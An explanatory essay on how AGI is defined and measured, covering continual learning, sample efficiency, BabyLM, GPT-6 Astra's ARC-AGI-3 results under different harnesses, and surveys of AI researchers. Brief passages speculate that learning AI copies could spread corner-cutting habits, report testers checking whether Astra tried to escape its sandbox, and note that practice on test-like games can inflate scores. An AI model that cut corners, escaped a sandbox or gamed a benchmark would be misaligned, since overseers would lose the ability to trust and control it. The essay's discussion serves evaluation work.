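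Sutskever would like to build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know rather little when it left the laboratory, and would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error in each job. Patel said that Sutskever was proposing a mind that can learn to do every job, whereas the idea behind OpenAI's charter was a mind that can already do them all, and Sutskever agreed. His teenager falls somewhere between the newborn and the surgeon, because it has the general understanding that a person picks up in fifteen years but no profession.

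He used two imaginary students to explain why current models are different. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. That would explain why a model can do very well on a hard test but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

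Sutskever had a stake in this view, since his company was pursuing a different approach from its larger rivals. He declined to describe the learning principle that he thinks current systems lack, and his main evidence that a machine could have it is that people do. He later clarified that existing methods would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

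Byrnes pictures AGI as a system that can work out how to do new things, and he insists that it must learn while in use. Patel quotes him on this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Byrnes is responding to the argument that AI has had a limited effect on the economy because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. He says that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. These immigrants are human-level in both senses, since they arrive with years of experience and then quickly learn how a new country works.

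He also denies that a system could pick up this ability by imitating people, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) considers proposals to give a language model continual learning by adding software that collects new data and uses it to update the model's weights. He says such a system might or might not work, but if it did, the learning would come from the added software and not from the model's imitation of people. A forum post called *Real AGI* also includes continuous learning from experience in its definition, which it describes as very similar to Byrnes's. The post says developers could add the missing kinds of learning to language models fairly easily, but some commenters expected years of difficulty.

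### Learning on the job today

A language model can already learn some things while in use. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation, or the manual for unfamiliar software, it can often apply what it has read straight away. Its weights don't need to change, because the new material is part of the text it is working from. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that the model loses everything it learns this way when the conversation ends, and compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories.

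Developers get around this by saving notes and giving them back to the model later. *Real AGI* lists four kinds of continuous learning in people: working memory, memory for particular events, the gradual build-up of knowledge and habits, and learning from reward. In 2024, its author credited agents built on language models with "one and a fraction" of the four. Notes can do much of what memory for events does, such as recording that a client hates phone calls, but they are a poor way to store what a violinist gains from a year of practice.

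People at the leading companies have expected continual learning to be solved soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, however, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely treated continual learning as a problem of context management, which means deciding what text to give the model. Managing context makes a trained system more useful at work, but doesn't make it a learner like Sutskever's teenager.

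### How much experience people and machines need

Turing assumed that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child, which has turned out to be far off. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) collects the figures usually cited for this comparison, though it argues that the comparison is misleading.

| Skill | Experience a person needs | Experience a machine has used |
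|---|---|---|
| Language | About 100 million words by age 12 | 15 to 40 trillion tokens |
| Driving | A few dozen hours of practice | About 200 million miles without a driver (Waymo) |
| The video game StarCraft II | Well under a year to become competitive | About 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of playing against itself (AlphaStar) |

A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about three-quarters of a word in English. The token counts come from companies that publish their models, such as Meta, whose Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Those are roughly 11 and 30 trillion words, equal to the total heard by about 110,000 and 300,000 children by the age of 12. The figure for children is rough. Recordings of families suggest that children hear a few million words a year from adults, or tens of millions by age 12, and researchers round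 this up to 100 million. If the true number is lower, the gap between models and children is even larger.

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), doubts that the companies have done much to close the gap. His term for learning from little data is "sample efficiency", which is close to what Chollet's definition measures. He thinks recent models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example.

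### Is the comparison fair?

The main objection to the table is that it compares people who already know a great deal with networks that start with random connections. A 17-year-old who takes thirty hours to learn to drive has spent 17 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Evolution has also prepared her eyes and brain for the task. The essay describes her as a pretrained system that needs only a little more training.

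An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which the essay recounts, shows how much people depend on this head start. They removed the clues players normally use from a simple computer game with platforms, ladders and monsters. In some versions, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects, or the background hid the ladders. People finished the original game in less than two minutes, but took more than twenty when all the main visual clues were missing. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. Hiding what objects looked like, or what they were for, made hardly any difference to a computer program playing a smaller version of the game, because it had never used those clues.

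A child also takes in far more than words. The essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million waking seconds up to age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each once predictable patterns are removed, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On these figures, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. Yann LeCun's earlier, better-known 2024 estimate for the child was higher, partly because it assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries eight times as much.

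Byrnes replied under the essay that people born blind, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Nearly all of the child's 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits are visual, so if those bits explained human learning, blindness should impair it much more than it does. Turing made a similar point in 1950, citing Helen Keller as proof that a pupil without sight or hearing could be educated as long as teacher and pupil could communicate somehow.

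Evolution also gives people a head start. Sutskever accepts that it may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which their ancestors have done for hundreds of millions of years. He doesn't think it can explain how quickly people learn mathematics or programming, because these skills are too recent. The size of the genome also limits how much evolution could have passed on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, and only a fraction of those concern the brain. That is too little to contain a library of skills, but it could contain a very good method of learning, which Sutskever suspects people have.

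The essay also points to the size of the brain. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given standard, and the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. *E*, *A* and *B* are constants, and the fitted exponents are α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between size and data, the size term (*A*/*N*^α) is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term (*B*/*D*^β). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big for the same total error. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. If the formula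 holds at such extremes, which nobody has tested, size accounts for a factor of less than 10 in a gap of more than 100,000.

Better methods help too. The essay cites EfficientZero V2, which builds an internal model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. With about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15. But it scored only about 100 on *Private Eye*, because that game requires long exploration with few rewards on the way. The human score was around 70,000. Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about human learning from results like this. Such a program also practises on imagined and remembered play, and he thinks this practice should count as part of its experience.

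These points make the figures in the table a poor measure of how much better people are at learning, but they don't show that anyone has built a human-level learner. Byrnes suggests a fairer test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then gets thirty hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no existing program could learn to drive that way, because if one could, the self-driving companies would have used it. The essay agrees that some ideas are missing. It still gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person, though nobody has run either experiment.

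### Training on a child's share of data

Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and given a model roughly what a child gets. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life in that period. The network received video frames and transcripts of what people were saying, and learned to match each remark with what the camera recorded at the time. The researchers then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

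So a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn to link many common words to objects from a small part of one child's experience. The network's task was easier than the child's in one way, because the transcripts had already divided the sounds into words. It also learned only to match words with pictures, which leaves out grammar and most of what people use language for.

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, focuses on grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, trace the scientific interest to an old argument in linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that the sentences a child hears are consistent with countless grammars, so children could not settle on the right one unless they were born with constraints specific to language. A language model seems to have no such constraints. If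 one learned grammar from as little language as a child hears, that would suggest that the constraints aren't necessary.

Competitors may use up to 10 million words in the smaller of the two main categories and 100 million in the larger. The organisers mostly test the models with pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic data generally fall short of human performance on grammar tests, and that replacing ordinary text with the kind of language children hear has mixed effects. Ordering the material from simple to complex, as a parent or school might, has not consistently helped either.

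The best entries don't learn much like children. The winner in 2024 learned from equal parts of the official BabyLM material, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. Speech to children made up only about 10% of its material, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category used none. Many of the strongest models also learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears the words in order. Since 2025 the rules have allowed up to ten passes through the material, so a model given 100 million words can process a billion in total. The first two competitions set no limit on repetition. Their organisers argued that people also remember and learn from what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues think the organisers didn't justify this assumption.

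*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit computation. A winning entry may therefore learn efficiently from words but use a lot of computation. In 2025 the organisers also ranked entries separately for performance on language tasks and for resemblance to people, acknowledging that the best learner may not be the most human-like one.

Even a complete success would be hard to interpret. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model gets only as much data as a child does, its behaviour depends mainly on what its designers built in, including its structure and training procedure. A good result would therefore show that some set of built-in tendencies is sufficient, but not that children have the same ones.

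Most of this work has been in English. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) assembles similar material for more than 45 languages, and the 2026 competition uses its English, Dutch and Chinese collections. Chinese researchers also started *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). Testing in more languages matters because a method that works only for English may depend on some feature of English rather than on a general ability to learn languages.

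### The order in which words arrive

Children and language models also learn words in different orders (Fyshe, 2025, *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*). Researchers ask parents which words their child knows, and define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children are reported to know it. Children's early words in English include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum". Chang and colleagues (2022) defined a similar threshold for language models and found that "on", "you" and "his" were among the first words learned.

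Models learn words roughly in order of how often they appear in the training text, and the most common words are mostly grammatical ones that carry little meaning on their own. A baby often hears "his" too, but hears "mommy" while seeing her face, hearing her voice and, often, being fed. Adults also speak to babies in short, clear sentences about whatever is in front of them, whereas a model trains on unrelated documents in random order. Parents' reports of the words their children know can be wrong in individual cases, but averaging over many families reduces the errors, and the difference between children and models in word learning is too large for those errors to explain.

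A child and a model can therefore both become fluent without going through the same stages. This means a half-trained language model is not equivalent to a two-year-old, and its behaviour is a poor guide to how a child-like learner would behave.

### When to test ability and behaviour

Testing a trained system is fairly simple once someone has chosen the tasks and the people to compare it with. Testers can run the test on the day training ends, and they don't need to consider how much training the system took. A human-level learner might fail every professional exam on that day, as any newborn would, so testers would have to give it experience and measure how fast it improved.

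Testers could find out which kind of system they have by placing it in several jobs that its developers had not prepared it for, giving it the same supervision as human recruits, and comparing its progress with theirs over six months. Patel suggested in his interview with Sutskever that a new recruit at Safe Superintelligence probably becomes productive within that time. A learner like Sutskever's teenager should start badly and catch up, while a trained system of the present kind might start well ahead and then improve very little.

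Employers may not care which kind of system they get. The essay on sample efficiency points out that a company pays for training once and can then run as many copies as it likes, so AI could replace people in many jobs even if it still needed 100 times as much data as they do. People would keep an advantage mainly in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model. The trained system is therefore usually the right thing to assess when forecasting job losses over the next few years. How well AI can learn matters more when asking whether it could take up an entirely new science or run a company through unforeseen events.

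If a model's weights stay fixed after release, testers can measure its dispositions beforehand and expect the results to remain relevant, although new instructions, tools or stored notes may still change its behaviour. A system that keeps learning may acquire new habits from its work, so earlier test results may become outdated. Turing expected that a learning machine's teachers would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", especially in the later stages of its education.

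Copies of such a system could also become quite different from one another, as people do when they enter different professions. Patel also raised the possibility that the copies might pool what they had learned, which human colleagues can't do. A habit of cutting corners that one copy picked up in a badly run office might then spread to all the others, including those working in hospitals. Whether or not an upbringing gave a machine human values, its developers would need to keep testing it as it learned. They would also need to compare it with suitable people each time, such as new recruits in the first month and qualified staff a few years later.

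## Tests of human level, and the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) covered the claim on the day of the release. Within days, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Astra is a trained system, but the result people cited most often came from a test of how well it learns.

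### A claim without a definition

Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman also left open which system he meant, writing that the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one" (quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that Huang's post also promoted the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had developed Astra. Huang had declared AGI's arrival before, and had more recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

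The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. These include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and a "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nobody had tried Astra on many of them, and for the imitation game the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. On the tests Astra had taken, OpenAI reported scores ranging from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The Society concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

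It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. In the same month OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A company can have separate models that together do many things without having one model that can do them all.

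### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The collection applies the idea of intelligence as efficient learning held by Chollet, who co-founded the foundation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a square, and then sees what has changed. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. An AI system receives a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

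Each game has several levels. The first is easy and lets the player discover the basic rules, and later levels combine those rules with new ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players can therefore rely only on very general ideas, for example that objects persist, collide and fall. Twenty-five games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of those to test commercial models.

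### How the scoring works

A player's score on a level depends on the number of moves:

S = (*h* / *a*)².

Here *h* is the human baseline, the number of moves a typical successful person needed, and *a* is the number of moves the AI system made. If people needed 10 moves and the system made 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that makes twice as many moves as people gets only a quarter of the credit. The squaring penalises systems that try everything until something works.

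The paper also limits the reward for beating people, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the results. Its text caps each level's score at 115%. The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132%, but the difference hardly matters because another rule caps the score for a whole game at 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another system that finishes all five levels but needs twice as many moves as people did scores 25%. Readers therefore can't tell from a mid-range score how many games a system can finish.

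The formula counts only moves, so a system can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. Legg and Hutter's formula also has no penalty for slow thinking.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same model on the same private games, but with different harnesses (the software around the model). OpenAI's headline figure is the best result in the right-hand column.

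| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long.

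OpenAI had described the effect of such settings about five weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move. The official harness at the time deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model could see what it had done but not why, and had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

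People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter's handling of memory is closer to the conditions under which people played. Someone who lost every thought after each move, with only a notepad to go on, would play badly too. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The lower score is therefore the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

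Scores from different harnesses can't be meaningfully compared, yet many news reports set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison.

A harness can also contribute some of the intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few of the public games. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. This objection applies less to Astra, because OpenAI designed the features in the Provider Adapter for general use.

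Practice on similar games would be a more serious problem. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the puzzles to the right colours, although the prompt never said which number stood for which colour. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but a developer could still generate large numbers of new games in the same general style for a model to practise on.

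### Who the humans were

ARC Prize found that Astra, running in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. What this result means depends on who set the baseline.

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco three days a week. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game if at least two finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

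People's success varied widely on the public games, which are supposed to be the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%.

The foundation sets the human baseline for each level at the median performance of the people who completed it, so on a hard level the baseline reflects a small and able group. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the completion rate of 42% makes the estimate plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its memory settings switched on, was therefore about 10 points behind the average tester and about 60 points behind the official human standard.

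In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user called the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get a striking result. That is too harsh, because the foundation published the selection rule, which was mainly meant to show that people can solve each game without training. The foundation has also made the baseline more lenient, since *h* was originally the second-best player's number of moves. But the user is right that "100% human-solvable" and "human level" are different standards. Astra's score of 99.9% puts it above both the average tester and the median successful one.

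The foundation paid participants a bonus for finishing games, not for using fewer moves. If it had rewarded using fewer moves, people might have stopped to think more often, and Astra's lead in moves might have been smaller. People also saw coloured shapes on a screen, whereas the models read each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on the test. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved a game from the same text when given the right harness.

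Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

The first ARC test shows how much the choice of people can change a baseline. Two people tried its private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts at the 800 public puzzles from more than 1,700 people. The average score was about 76% on the 400 training puzzles and 64% on the 400 evaluation puzzles. Yet for 790 of the 800, at least one person found the answer within three tries. A machine that scored 80% on such puzzles would be well below human level or above it, depending on which figure one picks.

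### Ten abilities and one number

ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of what people mean by intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to cover the rest, except abilities that require a body. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. They score ten of these out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

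| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

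In August 2026, the month before Astra came out, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. To score a model, somebody has to test it by hand on a long list of tasks, such as retelling a story after a delay.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Adding the two scores treats these abilities as if one could make up for the other. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90% for speed would earn 9 points towards AGI even if it couldn't retain anything between sessions.

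The alternative is to combine the scores so that one very weak ability sharply lowers the overall score. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, giving (9 × 90 + 1)/10 = 81.1%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, giving (90⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 57.4%. If the weakest score falls from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 81%, but the geometric mean drops to about 36%. If it falls to zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other nine scores are.

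Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this to the published scores. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58% in his version of the data. The 16% depends heavily on the number chosen. With ten abilities, a number a thousand times smaller would halve the result, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

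Fourati prefers to average over a whole family of means:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Each *s* is the score for one ability, and *n* is the number of abilities. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At lower values of *p*, low scores pull the result down even more. Averaging the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

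No formula can determine how far a strength should make up for a weakness. A woman who can no longer form new memories would get zero on the same item, and therefore a geometric mean of zero, though she may reason and talk as well as before. Few people would say that she has no general intelligence, but they might well agree that she couldn't start a new job. The geometric mean is reasonable for judging whether a system could take over a person's work, where one missing ability can make the rest useless. The separate scores are more informative than either mean for tracking progress from year to year.

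### Do AI test scores share a general factor?

Psychologists have another reason to speak of general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Statisticians measure this tendency by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In human studies that sum, called the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

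Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same with language models instead of people. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac, whom he cites, had found about 66% across 591 models.

The factor has since weakened. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. That was when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering, and these models gained more on mathematics than on tests of recall. The most recent group contains only four models, so Krakauer treats the decline as provisional.

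The early figure of 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because human studies usually compare people of similar age, whereas these models came out over several years and the later ones were better at everything. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and running speed would likewise rise together because the children differ in age. Krakauer adds that the models learned from overlapping text and that companies work to improve their results on well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores reflect achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

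A general factor describes how scores vary together, not how high they are. A group of models that were all poor at everything could still have a very strong general factor if some were slightly less poor than others across the board. The factor's strength matters for the Astra debate because it affects how well a single result predicts others. If the factor is weakening, a score of 99.9% on puzzle games is a less reliable guide to how well a model will do at bookkeeping.

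### Has AI already reached human level?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, and Agüera y Arcas still defends the claim. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026). He argues that people confuse generality with level of ability. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He thinks that predicting the next word forces a system to learn about nearly everything people write about, so there is no fixed list of tasks one can give it.

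One reply is that language and thought are separate in people, since brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. He may be right, but his argument supports the claim that the models are general, not that they have reached human level. A system that will attempt any task in words can still fail most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at 27 out of 100.

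The consultancy Forrester makes a more modest claim. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it judges that Astra meets the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier, but only at the first of four stages. Forrester sells advice about AI, so it also has a commercial interest. But it set its standard before the model existed, so its claim can be checked in a way that Huang's can't.

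Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use enormous computing power to answer simple questions. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. This standard concerns how a system learns, so a system could fail it and still do a person's job. Astra partly met the standard on ARC-AGI-3 by working out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, but it had already gone through a vast amount of training, and each game cost hundreds of dollars.

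Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Even with the first limitation, a system that could do everything an accomplished researcher can do, and do it faster, would be well above the human average. Most people would also lack the spark, if he means the kind that produces original scientific ideas.

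Marcus objected first to the missing definition, and accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. That is a good reason to say that Astra hasn't passed their test, but a weaker reason to say that it isn't general, because a test can be strong evidence of generality when passed and still be too hard for many general systems, or people. Marcus accepts that Astra looks like a real advance. In a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the world, which he had recommended for years.

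He was referring to the notes Astra kept during the games. Astra invented a compact shorthand in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where the player was, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize considers this among the most striking things about Astra's play. It calls Astra meaningful progress, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the test measures one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

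The two sides agree on most of what Astra can do. Judging by the games, it works out small, self-contained puzzles at or above human level, provided it can keep its own reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether it can store new knowledge over months or hold down a job.

### What a passed test leaves open

The games also show very little about how Astra would behave elsewhere. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Astra plays alone, so the games can't show whether it would help other people, deceive them or steal from them.

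The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and connects it with an agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt tells the system to win, and the system has to discover which arrangement of coloured squares the designers counted as winning. Success doesn't show whether the system has a drive of its own, just as working out the rules of an unfamiliar board game shows that a person is clever but not whether she would rather play something else.

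A system's conduct has to be tested separately from its ability. In one further trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it could write and run programs to help it play. Astra built maze solvers and planning tools. According to a footnote, the testers saw no evidence that it had tried to break out. They had to check for this separately because the score records only levels and moves.

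## Surveys, forecasts and a contract that depended on the definition

Anyone who asks experts when AGI will arrive has to define it, and the wording can change the answer by decades, even within a single survey. For several years a definition also mattered commercially, because a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Every task, or every occupation

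AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It wrote to people who had recently published in leading AI venues and asked when machines would reach various milestones. Two of the milestones sound almost identical. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the wording:

- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
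- "Full automation of labor" arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it "better and more cheaply than human workers".

Both questions came with instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts describes the survey as being about human-level capabilities, but a machine that did everything only as well as people, at the same price, would meet neither definition.

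The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, expected a 50% chance of each milestone. The 2024 dates come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
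|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In all four surveys, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation more than half a century after they could do every task. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. If anything, occupations should come first, because people do some tasks that are nobody's job.

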